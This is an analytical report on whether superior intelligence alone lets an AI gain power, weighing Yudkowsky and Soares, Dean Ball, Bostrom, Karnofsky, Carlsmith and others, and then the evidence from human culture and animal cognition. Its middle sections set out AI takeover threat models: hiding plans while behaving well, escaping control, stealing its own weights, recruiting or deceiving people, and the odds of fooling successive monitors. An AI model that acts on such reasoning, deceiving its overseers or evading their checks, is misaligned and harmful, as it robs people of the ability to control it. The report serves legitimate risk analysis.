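# Whether superior intelligence is enough to gain power

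## The claim, its critics and what they mean by intelligence and power

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine much more intelligent than any human could overpower humanity, and that its intelligence alone is reason enough to expect this. Critics doubt that intelligence can achieve so much without money, followers and time. Suppose a company builds a machine that reasons far better than any of its engineers and wants something they do not. The machine has no money, body or legal rights, and it runs on computers that belong to other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect humanity to lose to such a machine. Dean Ball, in *2023* (2026), an essay named after the year he formed his views, expects the machine to fail even without safeguards.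 Ball once advised the Trump White House on AI and has since joined OpenAI, where he opened the company's futures blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026).

Ball rejects the view that a large enough advantage in intelligence brings dominance, whatever resources its holder starts with. This report calls that view the sufficiency claim, and uses "resources" to mean money, equipment, access, allies and legal authority. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about facts of history, forecasting and economics, but some of it arises because the two sides use the word "intelligence" in at least three ways.

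### How the debate developed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Good, David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among the defenders of this idea, now often called the singularity hypothesis.

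Good's argument is about how a machine might become very intelligent, which is a separate question from whether it could then take power. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with both. François Chollet, who wrote the Keras programming library, argued against an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), but his reasons bear on power too. According to a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck on our intelligence. (A bottleneck is a scarce input other than thinking, such as experiments, capital or permission, that limits what more thinking can achieve.) Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017).

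The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman then argued, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), that an unpredictable world makes even brilliant long-range plans less effective. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, does not fit neatly into either camp. He expects a great deal from AI, but also expects extra intelligence to help less and less where other inputs run short. His best-known statement is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about how AI could change the world for the better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likened AI to electricity and the internet and expected people and organisations to keep control of it. In the text published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out the same year. Ball's essay followed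 in 2026, as did one by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who traced power among humans mainly to authority and trust.

### Three meanings of intelligence

Patel (2026) recounts the conversation that led to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Someone asked him what intelligence is, and he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived".

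Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the resistance of others. The ability to achieve one's goals is very nearly the same thing. If one of two identical twins inherits an army, he can achieve more of his goals in more domains, so by Patel's first definition he has become more intelligent than his brother. Anyone who defines intelligence this way can establish the sufficiency claim without any evidence about the world, because a being of enormous intelligence then has enormous power by definition. This leaves unanswered whether good thinking gets you power, which is what people wanted to know.

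Ball defines intelligence differently, as the ability to extract patterns from observed data. A more intelligent mind finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds the same pattern after less time with the data. Ball notes that people can still learn from far less data than language models can, an ability engineers call sample efficiency. He sees no law of physics that would preserve this lead, and strongly suspects that machines will overtake us within the next decade. But he disputes the inference that this would give them power. Aristotle was surely the more intelligent man, Ball writes, yet Ball would beat him in a standardised test in biology, a field that Aristotle helped to found. Intelligence in Ball's sense therefore does not guarantee knowledge, let alone power, since a mind could find every pattern in a century of election returns without winning any votes.

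The narrowest meaning is skill with abstract problems, roughly what an IQ test measures. Patel describes it as the ability to "manipulate abstract concepts and rotate shapes" and observes that the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful. That is fair, but the definition leaves out a lot of thinking that matters for power, such as reading a rival's mood or knowing when to make an offer. One reader of Patel's essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, pressed this point, arguing that an AI could in principle combine a great physicist's grasp of nature with Trump's feel for people, and that thousands of its copies could work together. Patel does not deny that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives. He objects that AI companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks like coding,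 and that skill at such tasks does not correlate strongly with power.

The sufficiency claim is trivially true under the widest definition of intelligence and looks trivially false under the narrowest. The natural fix is to define intelligence broadly but without reference to what anyone has gained. Yudkowsky and Soares attempt something like this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to their book. They divide intelligence into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (finding actions that lead to a chosen result).

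Prediction is fairly easy to separate from power, because a forecaster's score can depend only on her forecasts and what happens. A prisoner and a president who make the same forecasts then get the same score. The scoring rule can also reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q and announces the probability p. If her score is proportional to the probability she gave to whatever happens, she does best by announcing 100 per cent for the likelier outcome, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, her expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is highest when p = q, so she does best by announcing what she believes.

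Predictors can also be ranked by how general they are. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied in the MIRI piece that nobody faces all possible problems, because the real world has regularities, and some methods pick up more of them than others. His example is a coin of unknown bias. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for a coin with that bias but bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, will learn any fixed bias. After four heads in a row, it still gives tails a one in six chance. A human would also notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one in three chance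 of heads. This gives a rough ranking from narrow to general that doesn't depend on anyone's wealth or office. I don't think the theorem Chollet cited refutes it, because the theorem also covers imaginary worlds without regularities.

Steering is harder to separate from power, because how well people steer depends on the resources they have. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to address this in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another part of the companion. Saying that Magnus Carlsen is smarter than you at chess means, among other things, that he can beat you with fewer pieces. The wider the gap in skill, the more pieces he has to give up to make the game even. On this approach, Stalin's achievements as head of the Soviet state prove little about his intelligence, because he had the state's resources to use. A better test would be how he did against rivals who started with as much power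 as he had.

This reply to Patel works only up to a point. Chess pieces are easy to count, but there is no comparable count for trust, reputation or legal standing, and people acquire these partly by being clever, so "the same resources" is often a matter of judgement. The argument can also become circular again. If a superintelligence is by definition something that wins from a bad position, then a machine that loses was never superintelligent, and no defeat could count against the claim. Ball says he often meets this reasoning, in which a superintelligence could of course do something because it is a superintelligence.

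Yudkowsky and Soares use a more careful idea, which they call relative efficiency. Alice is efficient relative to Bob in a domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways she errs. They do not take this to mean that Alice knows everything, and they say that even a superintelligence could not work out the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The idea is a useful warning against plans that rely on a superior opponent overlooking the obvious. But relative efficiency does not guarantee a win, because a player who starts from a lost position can find the best move every time and still lose.

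It is therefore safest to define intelligence separately from success in getting what one wants. Intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, including problems about other people, and it may or may not bring that success. Others make similar distinctions. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power". Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate an individual's cognitive capacity from techne, their term for a wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. An engineer with a computer and a library has far more techne than the same engineer on a desert island, although the engineer's cognitive capacity is the same in both places.

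### Superintelligence and the returns to intelligence

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom describes three forms, some of which would help more than others in a struggle for power.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, by the definition that the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* takes from Bostrom. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter. A mind sped up by that factor would live through almost four months in each of our seconds. The outside world would seem very slow to it. This is also its weakness, because a shipment or a court case would still take as long as before.

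A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. It does best at work that splits easily into parts. The reading-group notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which does not split well. A person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Large organisations can also be slow. When someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, the company reacts no faster than the employee standing there. Digital minds might avoid some of these problems, because copies of one system could share memories and goals.

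A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to humans' advantage over other animals, and says it could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Barak and Edelman object that nobody has defined this form well, and guess that it would have to emerge from enough speed and parallelism. Their objection matters because the most dramatic versions of the sufficiency claim depend on quality. Governments and large firms can already get more thinking done by hiring more people, but not a kind of thinking that no person is capable of. Bostrom expects the difference between the forms to fade, since a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

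How much any of this would achieve depends on the returns to intelligence. If A(I, R) is what an agent achieves with intelligence I and resources R, the returns are how much A rises for a given increase in I, with R held fixed. This notation is a simplification, since nobody has a scale on which one mind is twice as intelligent as another in quality. The returns also follow a separate curve for each task. Few people would dispute Barak and Edelman's suggestion that AI would make much better chess players than kindergarten teachers.

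Even if returns to intelligence diminish, the power it brings may level off well above what it takes to beat humanity, so diminishing returns do not refute the claim that superior intelligence is enough to gain power. Steep returns do not prove the claim either, because they may stop when some other input runs out, and an agent with few resources would reach that point early.

### Three strengths of the claim

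People who argue about whether intelligence is enough to gain power often assume different starting resources. The boldest claim is that a superior intelligence wins from almost nothing, even as a machine with no money and no rights. A more moderate claim is that it wins with the access people ordinarily give an AI, such as accounts, software tools, computing power and many users. The most modest claim is only that it wins when the two sides have equal resources.

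If extra resources never hurt, a mind that can win from almost nothing can also win from a level start, but the reverse does not follow. Victories in level contests therefore only weakly support the boldest form of the claim, and a failure to win from nothing does not count against the modest form. The claim about ordinary access is the hardest to state precisely, because ordinary access grows as people hand over more of their work to AI. At some point an AI might hold more resources than the people opposing it, and it would no longer need to be cleverer than they are to win.

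Writers on both sides often treat evidence for one form of the claim as if it applied to another. Carlsen's ability to win a rook down shows that skill can make up for material, but he still has his other fifteen pieces, so he starts much closer to equality than to having nothing. Barak and Edelman's main thought experiment compares two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If they are right that the all-AI firm would have no great advantage, that counts against even the modest form of the claim. But the human executive also has powerful AI, so the gap in intelligence between the firms is much smaller than the gap between an unaided person and a superintelligence.

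The exchange over Ball's essay shows the same slippage. Ball argues that taking over the world has too many steps that require capital, hidden knowledge and dealing with unpredictable systems, which is mostly an argument about an AI that starts with little. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *what if superintelligence is just weak*, answers that an AI need not be omnipotent, only better than us, then gives the example of a billion robots and an AI that runs the military, the media and the biology laboratories. Such an AI might well win, but its strength would come largely from what people had already given it. The reply does expose a problem in Ball's argument, though, because he too foresees AI embedded in much of America's critical infrastructure, where it would already have much of the capital and access he expects it to lack.

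## Arguments from reasoning: how a superior mind could gain power

A machine with no money, body or legal rights would have to use its intelligence to get whatever else it needs. Defenders of the sufficiency claim point out that humans have already done something similar. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a mind with far more brain power should be able to go much further. This argument doesn't explain what steps such a mind would take, which Bostrom's 2014 book of the same title tries to do.

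### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. This table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as the notes on his three forms of superintelligence.

| Superpower | What the AI would gain from it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A more intelligent version of itself |
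| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human supporters, influence over what people decide, and a way out of human control |
| Hacking | Stolen money, hardware and infrastructure, and another way out of human control |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on the takeover |

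An AI has the hacking superpower, in the sense used here, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined. Being the best hacker in the world would not be enough. An agent that can out-earn, out-invent and out-plan everyone else put together has little left to do to gain power, so the hard part of the argument is showing how an AI could reach that level.

Bostrom argues that an AI can use one strong skill to gain the others. An AI that is very good at AI research could, for instance, give itself social skills. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a master manipulator could also persuade human researchers to improve it, and that a good enough hacker or trader could get the money to pay for help. Bostrom's takeover story has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over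 most of that work and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. Next it plans in secret while behaving well, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove the opposition.

But some of these gains depend on other people's permission. One member of the reading group imagined an AI that only trades shares, but does it so well that it makes trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets before letting that happen, and people would go back to trading in person and on paper. That is a good objection, because a fortune in shares is worth something only while other people honour it. A cautious AI could avoid notice by spreading its money over many accounts, but it would then have to grow its fortune more slowly. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the more basic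 objection that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat us without superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that a company trains a single AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Building on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and recruit people to hold property for them, until they had a headquarters that looked like ordinary human property. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would make this harder, but he expects such a large population to find a way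 around it.

This supports a different claim from the one about intelligence, because Karnofsky's AIs are no cleverer than skilled people. He writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, and his AIs would win by numbers, using hardware that somebody else had bought. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together against humans, and an AI that commands hundreds of millions of loyal copies already has enormous resources.

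### From an internet connection to people and machines

Yudkowsky and Soares start from much less. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, another page of their book's online companion, they argue that an AI isn't really stuck on its owner's computers if it can talk to users or reach the internet. Online, it can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. Presumably that includes earning or stealing money, though they say little about how.

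The AI can then get people to act for it by paying them, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. They also recall that when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them and had not been trying to win followers. In another of their examples, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

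Yudkowsky and Soares think software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a smart enough AI could make good use of existing robots. It might gain control of them through hacking or deceit, or companies might put it in charge of whole fleets. They add that it may not even need robots if it has a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

The examples are weaker than the argument. A crime boss who runs an organisation from prison usually built it before he was jailed. GPT-4o's admirers wanted a product back, and asking for it took little effort. The people who came for the parade gave up only an evening. None of them took serious risks for a machine over many months while the police were looking for them. But an AI that can approach millions of people doesn't need many such helpers, so it could find enough even if nearly everyone refused, as long as the people who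 refused didn't report it.

The book turns this route into a story about an AI called Sable, which Kraus (2025) summarises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable gets round its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and runs a copy that nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

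Kraus objects that people could make each obstacle in the story harder to overcome. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more capable AI writes. There could also be billions of other competent AIs by then, some of which might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. If they are right, a takeover would not require one AI to outwit all the others. But that depends on how well developers can control what AIs want, which is a separate question from whether intelligence is enough to gain power.

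### What changes when takeover is hard

The classic arguments for expecting an AI to seek power appear in Bostrom's book and much of Yudkowsky's writing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that they depend heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, by many different routes, with a very high chance of success. If that is true, hardly anything else about the AI matters. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone tells an AI to make at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. The benefit to the AI is tiny, but it is enough because the takeover involves so little effort and risk. Making the AI unwilling to lie or kill would not help much, because it could look for a route that involves nothing it considers lying or killing.

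An AI that might fail has to weigh its chance of success. Suppose it values a successful takeover at S, a failed one at F, and the best it can get by behaving well at B. If its chance of success is p, trying is worthwhile only when pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, which means that p must exceed (B − F)/(S − F). If S is 100 and F is 0, the AI needs better than a 60 per cent chance when good behaviour is worth 60 to it, and better than 95 per cent when good behaviour is worth 95. Carlsmith also counts how the AI feels about what it would have to do along the way, which this calculation leaves out. Those feelings matter more when there are few routes to power. If an AI can win only by hacking data centres and lying to people, even a rough aversion to hacking and lying might stop it.

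So an AI might be able to overpower humanity and still not try. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of winning could decide that the gamble isn't worth it, and nobody would learn how close the contest would have been. But the same formula implies that an AI that expects its developers to delete it might accept very poor odds, because it has little to lose.

A clever AI should at least be good at estimating those odds. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares make fun of the film villain Ultron, an AI that tries to wipe out life by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. When they asked GPT-4o for something more effective, its suggestions included an engineered virus. If ordinary viewers can see that a plan is bad, a superintelligence should see it too, so people can't count on being warned by a string of clumsy early takeover attempts. Carlsmith accepts that takeover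 may eventually be easy for extremely powerful AIs, but thinks that weaker AIs, for which it isn't easy, could help us prepare.

### Ball's case that intelligence is not omnipotence

Ball denies that any AI, however intelligent, could take over easily. In his March 2026 essay, he gives two examples from Yudkowsky of powers that Ball thinks people too readily credit to a superintelligence. In one, a superintelligence watches a few frames of a falling apple and works out the theory of relativity. In the other, it designs a genetic sequence that lets it build molecular machines and conquer the world with them. Ball says he too would support a ban on AI development if an AI could get from today's knowledge to complete molecular engineering more or less overnight.

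Ball does not believe it could, because he sees a gap between intelligence and knowledge. He adds to his comparison of himself with Aristotle the example of a baby who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 1,000, but whom Aristotle raises in ancient Greece. Ball strongly doubts that this child would invent all of modern science within a few decades. He argues that most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles, so people have to discover them through experiments and new businesses, which take time and often money. He adds that nobody can calculate in advance what some complex systems will do, and that some knowledge exists only inside organisations such as the chipmaker TSMC. He says "the doomers" treat intelligence as the only bottleneck because they think enough of it would remove all the others, a view he calls "just flatly untrue".

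Because of these limits, Ball argues that a takeover has too many steps involving capital, unpredictable systems and hidden knowledge, and that the AI would keep running into procedures with built-in human oversight. He does not claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough, but together they make him highly confident that AI is very unlikely to eradicate or enslave humanity, so he rejects a ban. He still expects people to misuse AI in ways that kill, perhaps on a catastrophic scale.

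Ball makes a strong case that intelligence has limits, and his critics mostly agree. It is harder to show that these limits would prevent a takeover. Ball doesn't establish how difficult each obstacle would be for a superintelligence to overcome, which he would need to do to support that conclusion.

### The reply that an AI need only be better than us

One reader, replying beneath Ball's essay, argued that a takeover would require far less than Ball assumed. People cannot predict where every river on a planet will run in fifty years, but they can build the complicated machines that print computer chips. The reader pointed to the well-known takeover scenario *AI 2027*, in which the AIs rely on ordinary politics, factory building and biological weapons. The reader conceded that a takeover would be unlikely if AIs could not do all the work the economy needs, largely because they could not keep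 themselves going afterwards.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026) responds to Ball's four obstacles. On capital, it reports that AI agents have already acquired cryptocurrency. It argues that people reshape complex systems all the time without predicting them perfectly, and that an AI would only have to do this better. To show that hidden knowledge can be obtained, it cites the Manhattan Project, which at least eight Soviet spies penetrated, and nine TSMC engineers who took over 1,000 photos of secret chip processes. It compares a superintelligence under human oversight to a prisoner cleverer than all the guards and the people who designed the prison.

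The spies do show that secrets leak, but the physicists at Los Alamos and the engineers at TSMC were insiders, so an AI would have to recruit people like them or break in another way. The TSMC engineers were also caught. The prison comparison has a similar weakness, since very clever prisoners do stay in prison, held by walls that need no intelligence to hold them.

An AI need only be better than its opponents, but this helps most when the two sides start with equal power. Ball's obstacles are harder for an AI than for humans, who already own the factories, run the banks and hold the passwords. If neither side can predict the economy, and nothing much changes as a result, humans keep what they have and the AI gains little. Humans' advantage shrinks as they hand more of their property and decisions to AI.

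*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* also describes a thought experiment in which ten thousand copies of a mind, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, work for a day while the rest of the world stands still. Together they do 100,000 days of thinking, or about 274 years. That would be plenty for checking software for flaws, since the copies could divide up the code. But each copy experiences only ten days, so they could not finish a line of thought that takes one mind a year unless they could split it up. They also could not run experiments while the world stood still.

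A commenter on *what if superintelligence is just weak* objected more broadly that Ball's argument would equally prove that humans cannot cause human extinction. If so, the argument must be flawed, because apparently we could. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes his team's study, which began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive. But a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Factories can already make such gases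 on an industrial scale.

Those results count against the claim that extinction is impossible. Ball says only that it is highly unlikely to come from AI, and one could consistently say the same about humans. The commenter also overlooks that a government that set out to make those gases would already have capital and engineers, and might run the inspections too. The commenter is right that capital, secrecy and oversight do not rule out extinction in general, but it doesn't follow that a newcomer without resources could get past them.

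According to the main post in the same thread, Ball's argument is a distorted version of one that the economist Robin Hanson made against Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson held that innovation is spread across so many people and firms that no single AI could race ahead of all its competitors. The post accepts this as a point about how quickly AI would take over and how many AIs would share in it, but not as a reason to think that humans would stay in charge. That seems right, because humans would still lose control if thousands of AI systems gradually outcompeted them, although this wouldn't show that any single system's intelligence was enough to gain power.

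### Adding up the steps

Ball thinks a plan with many steps will probably fail somewhere, while his critics think a clever enough agent will keep trying until it gets through. A calculation with invented numbers shows why both views seem reasonable and how much the outcome depends on whether the agent can retry. If a takeover has ten independent steps and the AI has a 90 per cent chance at each, its chance of completing them all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If it gets three independent tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens one time in a thousand. Its chance of completing the plan then rises to 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99 per cent. With harder steps, at 70 per cent each, the extra tries raise the chance from about 3 per cent to 76 per cent.

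The AI gets its extra tries only if nobody stops it after the first failure. Let d be the chance that a failed try exposes the AI and ends the whole plan. The AI's chance of getting through one step in up to three tries is 0.9 × [1 + 0.1(1 − d) + 0.01(1 − d)²]. Extra tries may also help less because they fail for the same reason. If a bank insists on seeing every new customer in person, an AI without a body gains nothing by applying three times. The next table starts from the case where the AI has up to three tries at each step and a 90 per cent chance of success on each try, and changes one assumption at a time.

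| Assumption | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent and nobody notices them | 99% |
| Each failed try has a 10% chance of ending the plan | 89% |
| Each failed try has a 50% chance of ending the plan | 58% |
| Half the risk of failing a first try comes from a permanent block on that step | 60% |
| All of that risk comes from a permanent block on that step | 35% |
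| A single shared cause decides whether every step succeeds or fails | 90% |

If half of all failures lead to exposure, the AI's chance of success is about 58 per cent, even with unlimited tries. Completed steps can also expose the plan. If nobody notices the failures, but each of the first nine completed steps has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who can stop the plan, the chance of success falls from 99 per cent to about 62. An essay in Noema, which grants that a general superintelligence may emerge, describes "checkpoints" on any path to extinction that would help people see when the danger was becoming more pressing. Such warnings help only if someone is looking for them and can act in time.

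The last row of the table counts against Ball's argument. Suppose every step succeeds unless the defenders' monitoring works, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it does. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance of success, but so does the whole plan, even with only one try per step. Multiplying the steps' chances together as if they were independent would give 35 per cent, which is far too low. The AI's own ability links the steps in a similar way, since an AI that fools the first five inspectors will probably fool the sixth. Shared causes therefore make a long plan more likely to succeed than Ball's reasoning suggests. They also make repeated tries less useful than his critics suppose.

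Reasoning of this kind can give good grounds for thinking a takeover is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a route on which people have already done many of the early steps, and Vermeer's team could not defend its hypothesis that no extinction scenario would hold up. Ball's obstacles make the route harder but don't rule it out. How likely a takeover is depends on the chance of success at each step, the risk of exposure and the links between failures, and nobody can work these out from the concept of superintelligence alone. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, whereas Ball calls such an outcome highly unlikely. Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts were much use and asked only whether an AI could succeed. It concluded that an AI would need to have our extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical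 systems, win human help while hiding its actions, and survive without us. The team thought someone might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, but gave no probability of this happening.

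## Comparisons between species: why humans dominate other animals

The most common evidence that superior intelligence is enough to gain power is that humans already dominate all other species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival in the wild now depends mostly on what people decide about forests and hunting. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that AI could put humans in the apes' position. Campanella (2024) gives the usual account in *Which AI Risks Matter?*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that led to humans. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but on this account humans came to dominate the world because they developed much bigger brains.

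Studies of people, such as those that compare national test scores with national wealth, cover only the range of human ability. The difference in intelligence between a person and a chimpanzee is much wider, and closer to what people have in mind when they argue that superior intelligence is enough to gain power.

Humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides individual intelligence. A person alone in a rainforest without tools would not dominate the chimpanzees there. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Hunters had probably helped wipe out many large animals by then, so early humans were not powerless. Still, people with brains much like ours lived for a very long time without dominating the planet.

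### Accumulated culture

The main rival explanation is that humans inherit knowledge. Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this cumulative cultural evolution, and *The SocialAI school* reports that he credits it with our most impressive achievements. On this view, humans came to dominate other animals because they learn from each other unusually well, and no individual had to be clever enough to invent much alone.

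If humans are simply better at thinking, small children should beat apes at every kind of task, but if humans are specialised for learning from others, children should lead mainly in tasks that involve other people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not started school or learned to read. The apes were 3 to 21 years old, and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

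*The lemur baseline* describes the battery's 16 tasks. Ten concern the physical world and include tracking a hidden object, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that will work. The other six concern other minds and include following a pointing hand and learning a solution from a demonstrator. In one of these six, an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) reports that the children copied the experimenter, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

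Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes.

That conclusion is stronger than the results allow. The demonstrators were human, so only the children learned from their own species. The study measured social learning with a single task. It also compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. A ten-year-old human would do far better than a toddler on the physical tasks, but would also have had years of teaching, so testing older children would not separate the two explanations either. Some other studies find that children do better on physical tasks too. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use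 behaviours* adds that children are better than chimpanzees at dropping a learned solution when a more efficient one is available.

The test battery may also be too coarse to detect some differences in reasoning. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens do about as well as great apes on such tests. The toddler study is good evidence that humans have a special talent for learning from others that appears early, but much weaker evidence that adult humans reason no better than apes.

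### Lost explorers and lost tools

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich looks at what happens to capable adults who lack the local culture. One of his cases is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, food for several years and more than a thousand books. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and in 1848 the 105 survivors abandoned them and set off on foot. They all died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations by hunting seals through the ice and making warm clothes from caribou skins. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island, learned from his Inuit neighbours, and completed the passage.

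Henrich's other well-known case is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia. In 1861 they and a companion, John King, were stranded at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers gathered and ate it too but kept getting weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they probably did not know the local way of preparing it. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until rescuers came. Their knowledge of how to live there kept him alive, and he did not need to be cleverer than his companions to benefit from it.

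These cases are imperfect experiments. Land that fed scattered families might not have fed 105 sick men at once, even if they had hunted as the Inuit did. The explorers also had only months to learn what their neighbours' ancestors had worked out over many generations. Their deaths show that ordinary human intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge when time is short. A much greater intelligence might have worked out what was wrong with the nardoo, but it would probably still have needed to try different ways of preparing it.

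If culture is important, a small and isolated group might lose skills as well as gain them. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that early Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but that their descendants did neither. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps a few thousand people and a simpler set of tools than the mainland.

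Henrich explained this with a mathematical model. Suppose everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most fall short, but a few are lucky or try something new and do better. If α measures the typical shortfall, β measures how widely the results vary, and N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to include learners who happen to do better than the person they copy, so its skills can improve even though most copies are worse than the original. Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than exp(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β is higher for tools that are harder to copy. A group needs about 1,700 learners to maintain its skill with a tool whose ratio is 8, and about 12,400 if the ratio is 10. A group of 4,000 learners would keep improving the easier tool and gradually lose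 the harder one.

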